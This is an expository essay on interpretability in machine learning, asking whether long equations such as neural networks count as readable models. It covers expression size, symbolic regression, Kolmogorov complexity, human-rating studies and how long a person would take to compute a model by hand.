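# Is a long equation still an interpretable explanation? Equation length, human calculation and the limits of readable models

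## Why it is not enough that a model is an equation

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a particular person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. A scientist hopes to learn something from a model besides its predictions, while a doctor or a judge may have to defend a decision based on one. Many researchers look for interpretability in equations because a trained reader can follow an equation on paper and because physics has made much progress with short ones. Neural networks, the large fitted models behind most recent artificial intelligence, are also equations, yet people routinely call them black boxes.

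### Formulas as trees

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$. The *parameters* $\theta$ are numbers set by fitting the function to earlier measurements, a process machine-learning researchers call "training". Newton's law of gravitation is a model in this sense, with one parameter, the gravitational constant $G$.

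Anyone can draw a formula as an *expression tree*. Every operator, function, variable and constant gets a node of its own, and the branches under an operator lead to whatever it acts on. Makke and Chawla (2022), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, use the formula $x_1x_2 - 2x_3$ as their example:

```
          −
        /   \
       ×     ×
      / \   / \
    x1  x2 2   x3
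```

A reader evaluates the tree from the bottom up. With $x_1=3$, $x_2=4$ and $x_3=5$, the left branch gives 12, the right branch gives 10, and the top node gives 2. The formula's *expression size* is the number of nodes in its tree, here seven. Researchers often measure simplicity by expression size, according to *A Greedy Search Tree Heuristic for Symbolic Regression* (2018), which counts eight nodes for $x^2\cdot(x+\tan y)$.

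Trees matter here because *symbolic regression* searches through them to find a formula. Ordinary regression fits only the numbers in a given formula, whereas symbolic regression also looks for the formula's form. The user supplies a library of pieces (plus, times, sine, some constants), and a program looks for a combination that fits the data, usually with a preference for small trees. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, credits John Koza's 1992 work with popularizing the idea. Koza's method, genetic programming, starts with a random population of trees, then repeatedly swaps branches between the better ones, alters a few nodes and keeps the trees that fit best. The search is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that always finds the best formula in a practical amount of time.

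Makke and Chawla use Coulomb's law to show the appeal of symbolic regression. Suppose the data are two charges $q_1$ and $q_2$, the distance $r$ between them, and the force $F$. A linear model, $F = \theta_0 + \theta_1q_1 + \theta_2q_2 + \theta_3r$, is easy to read because a negative $\theta_3$ means that the force falls with distance, but the model is wrong. A neural network would probably predict the force very well, but a reader could not see from it how the force depends on distance. Ideal symbolic regression would return $kq_1q_2/r^2$, which is both correct and readable.

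### A small network, written out

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve is tanh, an S-shape that runs from −1 to 1. A network with two inputs, three tanh units and one output is this equation:

$$y = v_1\tanh(w_{11}x_1 + w_{12}x_2 + b_1) + v_2\tanh(w_{21}x_1 + w_{22}x_2 + b_2) + v_3\tanh(w_{31}x_1 + w_{32}x_2 + b_3) + c$$

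It has 13 parameters: six $w$, three $b$, three $v$ and one $c$. Its tree has 40 nodes, which are the 13 parameters, six appearances of the inputs, 18 sums and products, and three tanh. Put in some invented numbers:

$$y = 1.5\tanh(0.8x_1 - 0.4x_2 + 0.3) - 2.1\tanh(0.5x_1 + 1.2x_2 - 0.7) + 0.9\tanh(-1.1x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.2) + 0.4$$

In the linear model of the electric force, one sign shows whether the output rises or falls as an input grows. In this network, as $x_1$ grows, the first unit raises $y$ and the other two lower it, by amounts that vary with both inputs. The slope of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is about −0.52 at $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ and about +0.25 at $x_1=2$, $x_2=4$. Finding these two slopes takes a derivative and six values of tanh, even though the network is far smaller than any that people use in practice.

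The same form grows quickly. With $d$ inputs and $m$ units in one layer there are $m(d+2)+1$ parameters, so a hundred inputs and a thousand units give 102,001. Most networks also stack their layers, feeding the outputs of one into the next, which makes the single equation grow much faster than the parameter count. A network with two inputs and five layers of 100 units each has about 41,000 parameters. Written as one equation with no abbreviations, it contains ten billion first-layer tanh terms, because each unit in a later layer needs its own copy of everything beneath it. An author can avoid the copying by naming intermediate results, but the reader then has 500 names to keep track of. Large language models use a few additional operations and have billions of parameters. According to SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026), the numbers in a 200-billion-parameter model, printed in 14-point type,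 would cover about 46 square miles.

### The argument

Put together, two things that researchers in this field say lead somewhere that few of them want to go:

1. Equations are interpretable.
2. Every neural network is an equation.
3. So every neural network is interpretable.

Makke and Chawla state the first premise when they write that models are interpretable "if expressed as mathematical equations". Soon afterwards they write a network out as a nested formula and call it uninterpretable. These claims don't contradict each other, because Makke and Chawla also require that a person be able to trace the relationship between input and output "in a succinct manner". *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, with "concisely" in place of "succinct", and also calls networks uninterpretable. Both works mention this condition only in passing, and neither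 definition includes a way to measure it.

The second premise is hard to deny. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, grant it but add that networks are equations of a very different kind from those in physics and engineering textbooks. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) gives one general mathematical form for every feedforward network (the layered kind above), but counts it as a drawback that the form does not intuitively describe the behaviour. Reserving the word "equation" for compact expressions made of familiar functions would only move the missing condition into the definition of the word.

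Gambhir and colleagues partly accept the conclusion that a deep network is interpretable. They allow that one can "technically" interpret it, because it usually exists as code that its user can inspect in full, but they call this "nigh-impossible in practice". They compare it to predicting the output of a pseudo-random number generator, which a person could do in principle but not in practice. Interpretability that nobody can exercise doesn't seem worth defending, so the first premise has to change to include a further condition that an equation must meet if it is to count as interpretable.

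### Candidates for the missing condition

Length is the obvious measure of whether an equation is interpretable, and the usual one in practice. Rowan and Doostan tabulated what sixteen works on discovering equations from data meant by "interpretable", often inferring this from context because few of the works define it. All sixteen meant sparsity, or a compact expression in familiar functions. Eight also meant that a reader can easily infer the model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Only two included the physical mechanism behind the terms.

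The criteria of calculation time and meaningful parts both come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Knowing this explains little about the finished equation, so it can't repair the first premise. The other two properties might, but a model can have either without the other. Each weight in a linear model with ten thousand terms may have a plain meaning, though nobody could work through the sum by hand in reasonable time. A patient person with a calculator can work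 through the 13-parameter network without learning what $b_2$ is for. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since large enough ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Rowan and Doostan want a link to known mechanisms instead. By their definition a learned model is interpretable when one can derive it from basic physical principles, or when it is an empirical component (a measured material law, say) of a model that one can so derive. Their main argument is a thought experiment. Load the free end of a beam with a force $F$, measure how far it moves, and suppose that the fit is

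$$u = \lambda_1F - \lambda_2F^2.$$

An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam getting stiffer as it deforms. If $F$ is instead hours of study and $u$ is performance on a test, the equation is the same, but the engineer can no longer interpret its terms this way. The engineer's understanding came from prior knowledge of beams. Similarly, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were compact and predicted well, but Kepler did not know why they held. Newton explained them some seventy years later by deriving them from gravity.

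This is a good argument that shortness isn't sufficient for a scientist's understanding, but using it to repair the first premise has an awkward consequence. Rowan and Doostan also discuss a fitted formula for the energy stored in a deformed material, a line-long logarithm of a product of exponentials. They concede that nobody can interpret it by inspection, yet they count it as interpretable because its place in the theory is clear. They say this would remain true if the formula were a full-sized general neural network. Some networks would therefore count as interpretable, which is the conclusion the repair was meant to avoid. Their condition establishes what a quantity is and where it belongs in physics, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the number is calculated from the inputs.

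### Structure and scientific content

Gambhir and colleagues use separate words for these two kinds of understanding. They define *interpretability* as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. They liken it to description length, roughly how much it takes to write the model down. *Explainability* is the ability to map that understanding onto existing scientific knowledge of the subject. One of their examples is the formulas that astronomers use for the density of dark matter around galaxies. These have few parameters, and it is easy to see how each one changes the curve, but nobody can explain why the curve has that shape. By these definitions, the formulas are interpretable but not fully explainable, as were Kepler's laws during his lifetime. Rowan and Doostan use "interpretability" to mean something close to what Gambhir and colleagues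 call explainability, so part of the disagreement is over words.

Their review rests on the axiom that machine-learned models are no different from classical ones, which scientists build without machine learning, "except in size". The argument is that both are functions with parameters that people fit to data. Gambhir (2025), in the lecture slides *Interpreting "Interpretability" In ML and Physics*, makes the axiom plausible by comparing Newton's formula for planetary motion, which has a single constant, with a neural network that computes the same forces. A physicist can use the formula to tell, without computing anything, how the force changes when a mass or a distance doubles, and to guarantee that closed orbits exist, but can do neither with the network.

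If the axiom is right, no line separates readable models from unreadable ones, and the missing condition has to be a matter of degree. But the axiom is looser than it sounds. When they define a model, Gambhir and colleagues allow that the two sorts also differ in "specific functional forms" and in implementation. In a footnote they set aside networks with so many parameters that the model becomes a physical system in its own right, and the question may well be most pressing for those networks. Gambhir's own examples also aren't ordered by size. The slides rate $f(x)=3x+2$ as highly interpretable, a three-layer image classifier as somewhat interpretable, and a pseudo-random number generator as barely interpretable. Yet a simple generator is much smaller than the classifier and fits on one line. It multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant, divides by a third and keeps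 the remainder, and a schoolchild could carry out a step of it.

Gambhir and colleagues rank models by interpretability, with deep networks near the bottom and simple fitted formulas at the top. They write that this ranking "should not be taken as gospel", because the model's designer or user decides what they can interpret. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless the person making it says who the reader is.

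### When the model is not its own explanation

A model is its own explanation if the person who needs it can read it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends such models for medicine and criminal justice because they "provide their own explanations" that match what the model computes. The alternative is to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation will be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and even where the two agree, they may reach the same prediction in different ways. For example, models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could match many of the predictions but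 misrepresent how the original made them.

Rudin also argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original, and adds that the original would then be interpretable. But every network already has a completely faithful account of itself, its full equation, and that equation does not help anyone understand the network. Rudin's added remark holds only if a person can take in the explanation, which is the same condition that was missing from the first premise. The one way out is to find a much shorter formula that agrees with the network on every input. Researchers do run symbolic regression on trained networks with something like this in mind, but they can generally expect only an approximation, and Rudin's objection then applies to it.

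## What makes an equation long

Two formulas can have the same expression size and still be very different to read. These have five nodes each:

$$u(z+x) \qquad\qquad e^{\sqrt{\log(t^2)}}$$

Both expressions come from a list that Icke and Rosenberg (2012) showed to volunteers in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*. The first multiplies one quantity by the sum of two others. The second squares a single quantity, takes the logarithm, takes the square root, and raises $e$ to the result. Its count of five nodes depends on the convention of treating squaring as one operator. A program that stores $t^2$ as a power, with the exponent as a separate node, counts six.

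### Measures that count symbols

*Tree depth* is the number of nodes on the longest path from the top of the tree to the bottom. The product has three levels and the nested formula has five, so the product is simpler by this measure. Counting variables reverses the order, because the product has three and the nested formula has one. *Visitation length* combines size and depth by counting the nodes in the branch that starts at each node and adding up the counts. It is 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 for the product and 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 for the nested formula.

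*Description length* measures a formula's length in bits. If writer and reader agree on a list of $n$ symbols, specifying one symbol takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so a formula of $k$ symbols takes $k\log_2 n$ bits. Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, use kinetic energy, $m\times v\times v/2$, as an example. Apart from the constant, it has six symbols of four kinds, which take $6\log_2 4 = 12$ bits. The constant 2 takes one more bit, for a total of 13.

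Each fitted parameter makes an equation longer, by an amount that depends on how precisely the writer has to state it. A parameter needs many digits if a small change in it would spoil the predictions, but only one if almost any value between 0.3 and 0.5 would work. Expression size does not reflect this difference.

| Measure | $u(z+x)$ | $e^{\sqrt{\log(t^2)}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expression size | 5 | 5 |
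| Tree depth | 3 | 5 |
| Number of variables | 3 | 1 |
| Visitation length | 11 | 15 |
| Description length (bits) | 11.6 | 11.6 |

### One function, several lengths

Each of these numbers describes an expression, which is one way of writing a function. A function is the rule that takes inputs to outputs, and it can be written in many ways. *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x$ and $10000x - 9999x$, which always have the same value, although the first has one node and the second has seven.

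A less artificial case comes from a 2022 contest between symbolic regression programs, which de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, organised and analysed. They generated data from the first formula below, and a program called Bingo returned the second:

$$0.4x_1x_2 - 1.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 + 1$$

$$0.4(x_1+6.25)(x_2-3.75)+10.37$$

Multiplying out Bingo's version gives the original, except that rounding leaves a constant term of 0.995 instead of 1. The original has 15 nodes and Bingo's version has 11. The original makes it easy to see that the output is 1 when both inputs are zero, while Bingo's version makes it easy to see that the output stays at 10.37 for any $x_2$ when $x_1$ is −6.25.

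Slightly wrong constants can hide a short form altogether. On a harder problem in the same contest, the true formula had the denominator $0.2(x_1^2+x_2^2)+1$, and a program called Operon returned this one:

$$(0.2x_1^2+1)\sqrt{\frac{0.19x_2^2}{0.2x_1^2+1}+1}\;\sqrt{\frac{0.21x_2^2}{0.2x_1^2+1}+1}$$

If 0.19 and 0.21 were both 0.2, the two square roots would be equal, their product would have no root sign, and the expression would shrink from 41 nodes to 11. With the actual constants, no rule of algebra allows this simplification, although the two denominators have nearly the same values. As de Franca and colleagues point out, automatic simplification therefore misses some formulas that are correct for practical purposes.

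### What a definition saves

Length also depends on which functions have names. The 13-parameter network written out earlier has 40 nodes, three of them tanh. A reader whose calculator has an exponential key but no tanh key can replace $\tanh z$ by

$$\frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1} \qquad\text{or by}\qquad 1-\frac{2}{e^{2z}+1}.$$

The first replacement copies $z$, a nine-node expression, and brings the network to 97 nodes. The second brings it to 64. No finite expression using only addition and multiplication equals the exponential, so it cannot be broken down further into those operations.

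An equation can also be made as short as we like by defining new symbols. If $N(x_1,x_2)$ is defined as the whole network, the model becomes $y = N(x_1,x_2)$. Richard Feynman jokingly did the same with physics in the second volume of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* (1964). He moved everything in each law to one side, squared it, and added up the squares for all the laws to get a total, $U$. All of physics is then the equation $U=0$. Feynman's point was that the simplicity is a trick, since anyone who wants to use the equation has to unpack the definition of $U$, which brings back all the original laws.

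A fair count therefore includes the definitions. Some of them still reduce the total length because the formula uses them repeatedly. Consider the rule $x_{k+1} = 4x_k(1-x_k)$, which turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. Twenty steps take sixty operations if each result gets a name. Without names, the expression for each step contains two copies of the previous one, so the expression for $x_{20}$ in terms of $x_0$ has 6,291,451 nodes. Naming the results avoids most of that length and also saves work, because each result is calculated only once.

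Other definitions take little effort because the reader learned them long ago. An engineer treats sine as one symbol because they know its shape, its period and its slope at zero. A child who doesn't know sine has to learn all this before the symbol is useful. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) defines human-readable functions by elementary functions and a level of complexity that match the user's knowledge. $N$ is a poor symbol by this standard because nobody knows anything about it except its definition.

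### The shortest possible description

Could some measure of length avoid depending on how a person happened to write the function? Andrei Kolmogorov's answer in 1965 was to take the shortest description there is. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that makes a general-purpose computer $U$ print $x$ and stop:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

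One can measure a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. By this measure, $x$ and $10000x-9999x$ have the same complexity because they are the same function.

The choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language, still matters, but only up to a constant. If $V$ is another general-purpose computer, then

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of a program that makes $U$ imitate $V$. The constant is the same for every $x$, so it hardly matters for an object of a billion bits. It matters a great deal for the formulas that people call interpretable. Kinetic energy took 13 bits, and a program that imitates another language may take many thousands. Someone could even design a language in which one particular neural network is a built-in command. The theorem allows this, with a constant about as long as the network. Kolmogorov complexity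 therefore doesn't settle which of two short formulas is shorter.

No program can compute the complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. If one could, a short program could go through all strings of bits in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the complexity it had just calculated. In general, then, a short expression for a function puts an upper limit on its complexity, but failing to find one doesn't show that the function is complex. The problem is milder in a small fixed vocabulary without loops, where a program can list every formula up to a certain size, a method called exhaustive symbolic regression.

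Short descriptions can also take very long to carry out. The rule $x_{k+1}=4x_k(1-x_k)$ happens to have a shortcut:

$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right).$$

This formula replaces the six million nodes for $x_{20}$ with about ten. Nobody knows a comparable formula for the rule with 3.9 in place of 4. A program for the billionth value is still only a line or two long, but as far as anyone knows it has to go through a billion steps.

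Charles Bennett, in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), proposed a measure for this. The *logical depth* of an object is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, among programs at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest:

$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\text{time}(p) : U(p)=x,\ |p| \le K_U(x)+s\}.$$

The definition includes the allowance $s$ because the shortest program may be much slower than one a few bits longer. A random string of digits has high complexity but little depth, since the best program just contains the string and prints it. The first billion digits of π have lower complexity and more depth. A reader calculating with a formula has to deal with both complexity and depth, but counting symbols measures at most the complexity.

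### A large sum that equals one line

Physicists have found a short expression for a quantity that seemed to require a very long one. Gluons are the particles that carry the force between quarks. To predict how often they scatter in a certain way, physicists calculate an *amplitude*, a complex number whose squared magnitude gives the probability. The standard method is to draw every Feynman diagram, each representing one way the particles can interact, and add up the corresponding algebraic terms. Even in the simplest approximation, a calculation with six gluons requires 220 diagrams, and one with ten requires more than ten million.

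In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor proposed a formula for any number $n$ of gluons, two of which spin in the opposite sense to the others. Physicists now write it, for one fixed ordering of the gluons and without constant factors, as

$$A = \frac{\langle 12\rangle^4}{\langle 12\rangle\langle 23\rangle\cdots\langle n1\rangle}.$$

Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later.

The angle brackets are defined symbols, but they account for little of the formula's brevity, unlike the notation in $U=0$. Each $\langle ij\rangle$ stands for an expression in the energies and momenta of gluons $i$ and $j$, which has 31 nodes in one common convention. With every bracket expanded, the formula for $n$ gluons has $32n+33$ nodes, or 353 for ten gluons. For the same fixed ordering, ten gluons need 12,925 diagrams, many of which contribute long expressions of their own. Each further gluon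 adds 32 nodes to the formula but more than quadruples the number of diagrams. The formula is so much shorter because most of the sum over diagrams cancels, which nobody could see by looking at the diagrams one at a time.

A related preprint from February 2026, *Single-Minus Gluon Tree Amplitudes Are Nonzero* by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, studied the case in which only one gluon spins in the opposite sense. This amplitude is nonzero for certain special arrangements of the momenta, though physicists had generally presumed it was zero. The team worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand and got long expressions. They reported that GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, reduced these to much shorter ones and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. One of the five authors signed on behalf of OpenAI, so the company had an interest in this account.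 Other physicists can still check the short expressions against the long ones by algebra or by putting in numbers.

### Do people find short formulas easier?

De Franca and colleagues scored the simplicity of formulas in their contest by counting nodes. By this measure, the chain $f(g(h(x)))$, with four nodes, is simpler than $f(x)+h(x)\cdot g(x)$, with eight. But they note that the longer formula can be easier to reason about. Suppose $f$ is sine, $g$ the exponential and $h$ the square root. In $\sin x + \sqrt{x}\,e^x$, a reader can consider the two terms separately. The first stays between −1 and 1 while the second grows without limit, so the sum soon climbs steeply. In $\sin(e^{\sqrt{x}})$, the reader has to follow a value through all three functions to see that the output oscillates faster and faster.

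De Franca and colleagues didn't test the remark on anyone, and some chains are easy to understand. If all three functions are increasing, so is the chain, whereas a product of increasing functions need not be. The contest did include one human judge, an infectious-disease expert, but she rated how much she trusted models of COVID-19, and she could see each model's accuracy and simplicity scores as she did so.

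Icke and Rosenberg had already compared the size of expressions with how difficult people found them. They showed 25 expressions, for ten seconds each, to 20 people who held or were working towards graduate degrees. The participants then wrote each expression from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). Size accounted for 79% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 65% for tree depth. Every expression with seven nodes or fewer had a median rating of 0.3 or below. The two five-node formulas at the start of this section received similar ratings, 0.2 and 0.25, and 19 of the 20 participants copied each correctly.

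Among longer expressions, size explained less:

| Expression | Size | Median difficulty | Correct copies (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log x+\log y-\log t-\log x$ | 11 | 0.375 | 12 |
| $(tx/u)-((y-z)/x)$ | 11 | 0.625 | 2 |
| $((\log t\cdot\sqrt{u})+(t+x)-y^2)/(tz)$ | 16 | 0.85 | 0 |
| $tx+uy+zy+xu+tz$ | 19 | 0.637 | 2 |

The sum of five products is the longest of these expressions, but participants rated it easier than the 16-node quotient. Icke and Rosenberg's formula, fitted to the ratings, treats an expression as harder when it is deeper or larger and easier when it is divided into more self-contained blocks.

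Their task mostly tested memory for symbols. A person can copy $\log t + \log u$ without knowing what a logarithm is, and nobody had to calculate a value or say how an output would change. The first expression in the table equals $\log(y/t)$, because the two $\log x$ terms cancel. We can't tell from the experiment whether anyone noticed this, but noticing it would be a better sign of understanding than a correct copy.

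In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked questions that require some understanding. Their online survey drew on 1,000 randomly generated formulas and gave each respondent eight multiple-choice questions. Four were about simulatability, such as which of four numbers is closest to a formula's output for certain inputs. The other four were meant to test decomposability and were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether its output stays bounded. Respondents also stated their confidence in each answer. The survey collected 334 responses, with 2,672 answers in total.

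Virgolin and colleagues then grouped formulas with the same structural counts, which left 73 data points, and multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. To these scores they fitted

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{na} - 4.5\,n_{nac},$$

where $\ell$ is expression size, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{na}$ the number of operations other than plain arithmetic (sine, say), and $n_{nac}$ the number of times one of these acts directly on another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9. Wrapping a sine around another sine lowers it by 8.6, nearly ten times as much. The chain $f(g(h(x)))$ scores 57.6 and the longer $f(x)+h(x)\cdot g(x)$ scores 64.8, which agrees with the remark from the contest.

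The formula accounts for about half the variation in the survey scores, and it can be badly wrong outside the survey's range. It gives the 40-node network 50.4, slightly better than the 49.0 it gives a chain of four functions with one input. The survey's formulas had a maximum depth of four and never included tanh, so there is little reason to trust the network's score. The survey scores also mix correctness with confidence, and Virgolin and colleagues combined the two kinds of question, assuming that both measure interpretability equally well. They didn't analyse how long people took, though other researchers have done so for people using models.

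Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming*, used eight structural measures to guide searches for formulas on six data sets, then judged the resulting formulas on their own. On one data set, the searches that minimised size or visitation length returned formulas with no input variables, which are short but explain nothing about the data. The formulas that the researchers considered most interpretable usually came from using several measures at once. Because the study had no outside participants, this is weak evidence about readers in general, but it fits the survey's finding that size is only one of several things that matter.

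### Rounding errors and readability

Yu and colleagues propose a measure that isn't about length. A calculator rounds every intermediate result, and later steps can shrink or magnify the error. Their *Effective Information Criterion* (EIC) measures the worst magnification anywhere in the tree. For each node $k$ they calculate

$$s_k^2 = 1 + \sum_i \kappa_{k,i}^2\, s_i^2.$$

The 1 stands for the node's own rounding error. The sum runs over the nodes directly beneath it, and $\kappa_{k,i}$ is the percentage by which the result changes when input $i$ changes by one percent. Variables and constants have $s=1$. After averaging $s_k^2$ over the data and taking the square root to get $\bar s_k$, they define

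$$\text{EIC} = \max_k \log_{10} \bar s_k,$$

which is roughly the number of significant digits lost at the worst step.

The EIC of $x$ alone is 0. In $10000x-9999x$, each multiplication gives $s^2=3$. The subtraction has $\kappa$ values of 10,000 and 9,999 in size, because a one percent change in either product is about 100 times the difference between them. This raises $s^2$ to about $6\times10^8$, so the EIC is about 4.4.

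Expression size also favours $x$ here. The two measures disagree about this pair, which are again the same function:

$$\sqrt{x^2+1}-x \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{x^2+1}+x}$$

The first has eight nodes and the second has ten. At $x=1000$, a calculator that keeps seven digits gives 0 for the first and the correct 0.0005 for the second. The EIC at that point is above 6 for the first and below 1 for the second. The longer form is arguably also easier to interpret, since a reader can see that the value is always positive and approaches $1/(2x)$ when $x$ is large.

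On 133 benchmark problems with known formulas, the true formulas typically had an EIC below 1. Yu and colleagues found that the symbolic regression program PySR returned very short formulas, which averaged nine nodes and an EIC of 2.1. Formulas from another program, AI Feynman, averaged 113 nodes but an EIC of only 1.2. In a summary of *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Yu and colleagues conclude that compact and accurate formulas may still explain poorly how the variables relate.

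Yu and colleagues also tested EIC on 108 volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, whom they describe as experts. They chose 172 pairs of formulas fitted to 19 data sets with one or two inputs. The formulas in each pair differed by at most two in size and 0.02 in $R^2$ (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1), but by at least two in EIC. Each volunteer saw ten pairs and picked the formula they found more interpretable in each. After the researchers discarded hasty responses, 840 or 870 choices remained (the appendix and main text give different totals). The volunteers picked the formula with the lower EIC 69.8% of the time.

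Guessing would give 50%, so the preference is real but moderate, even though the pairs were chosen to have large differences in EIC. The volunteers may have been reacting to nested functions rather than to instability. Yu and colleagues matched the pairs for size and accuracy but not for nesting, and their illustration of an unstable formula contains $\sin(\sin(\cot x))$. A dislike of nesting would also agree with the 2020 survey. The volunteers only stated a preference and didn't have to calculate or predict anything.

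The EIC also behaves oddly near zero, because relative error is infinite wherever a value is zero. Even $x-1$ has no finite EIC if the data are spread evenly over a range that includes $x=1$. In a finite sample, its EIC depends on how close the nearest data point is to 1, which few people would say affects how readable $x-1$ is.

The volunteers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A single formula for interpretability can't match everyone's choices, and some researchers have tried learning a separate measure for each user. In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues studied a system that repeatedly shows a user two formulas, asks which is more interpretable, and steers the search towards that user's taste. In a blind comparison after only a little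 feedback, participants tended to prefer ready-made formulas to those the system had tailored to them. Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the system may need to collect feedback for longer.

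## How long a person needs to work a model by hand

Simulatability is a harder test of a formula than whether someone prefers it to another, because a person has to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton also gives a stricter version, in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once. A decision tree is a branching list of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question until the reader reaches a *leaf*, which holds the prediction. As a tree grows, its total size can increase much faster than the number of questions any one input has to pass, so a person may be able to work out a prediction by hand even when the tree is too large to contemplate at once. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

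Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity may span only several orders of magnitude. An impatient reader might allow a minute and a devoted one a month of full-time work, about ten thousand times as long. The time needed to work a model by hand varies far more than that from one model to another.

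### Counting operations

Virgolin and colleagues note that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. One option is to measure a time. *Human reproduction time* is how long a particular person, with particular aids, needs to compute a model's output from its inputs. If the calculation has $n_i$ operations of kind $i$, and each takes the person $t_i$ seconds, the total is

$$T = \sum_i n_i t_i.$$

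The time a person needs to work a model by hand means little unless we also know how accurate the answer has to be and how often the person gets it right. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) has a notation that could express both, in which $u$ is the fraction of inputs on which a person's output differs from a system's by less than a tolerance $\delta$.

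Suppose every operation takes ten seconds, roughly the time needed to enter two numbers into a calculator and write down the result. A comparison, such as "is the patient over 60?", counts as one operation.

| Model | Operations written down | Operations for one output | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 10 operations | 10 | 10 | 1 min 40 s |
| The 13-parameter network | 21 | 21 | 3.5 minutes |
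| Linear model with 100 terms | 200 | 200 | 33 minutes |
| Balanced tree with 1,024 leaves | 1,023 | 10 | 1 min 40 s |
| Network with a million weights | 2 million | 2 million | 230 days |
| Network with 100 billion weights | 200 billion | 200 billion | 63,000 years |

The linear model needs a multiplication and an addition for each term. The networks in the last two rows need the same for each weight, if each weight is used once per output and the curves inside the units are ignored. The figure of 230 days is for working around the clock; at eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the job would take nearly three years. The last row is for a network the size of a large language model, which repeats the calculation for each *token* (a word or part of a word) it produces. An answer of 100 tokens would take more than six million years.

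The slowest model in the table takes twenty billion times as long to work by hand as the fastest. Lipton's range for what counts as a reasonable time spans only several orders of magnitude, so people could disagree about whether the linear model falls within it, and perhaps about the million-weight network, but not about the language model.

The tree contains 1,023 tests but is as quick to use as the ten-operation formula, because it is balanced and each answer rules out half of the remaining tree. If the same tests formed one long chain, with an exit at each, a person could have to work through all of them for a single input, which would take almost three hours. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that a tree's maximum depth limits the complexity of any single prediction.

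*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models that researchers usually consider interpretable, requires both of Lipton's subtypes, meaning that a person should be able to inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output. For ordinary decision trees, it enforces this by limiting depth. A depth limit keeps the calculation short but only loosely limits how much a person has to inspect, since a tree of depth ten can still have 1,024 leaves.

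Making a tree smaller can also make each step slower. *Literati* (2026) builds trees in which each node applies a curve to one input instead of comparing it with a single threshold. One of these nodes can replace several ordinary ones, and the user can still trace a prediction from root to leaf by hand. But reading a value off a curve probably takes longer than checking whether a number is above 60, so the working time falls by a smaller proportion than the number of nodes.

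### What a calculator changes

Multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper takes most people several minutes, because it requires 36 single-digit products and then a long addition. With a calculator, it takes only as long as pressing the keys. The available keys also determine what counts as one operation. Without a tanh key, the 13-parameter network requires 33 operations instead of 21, which brings the total time to five and a half minutes.

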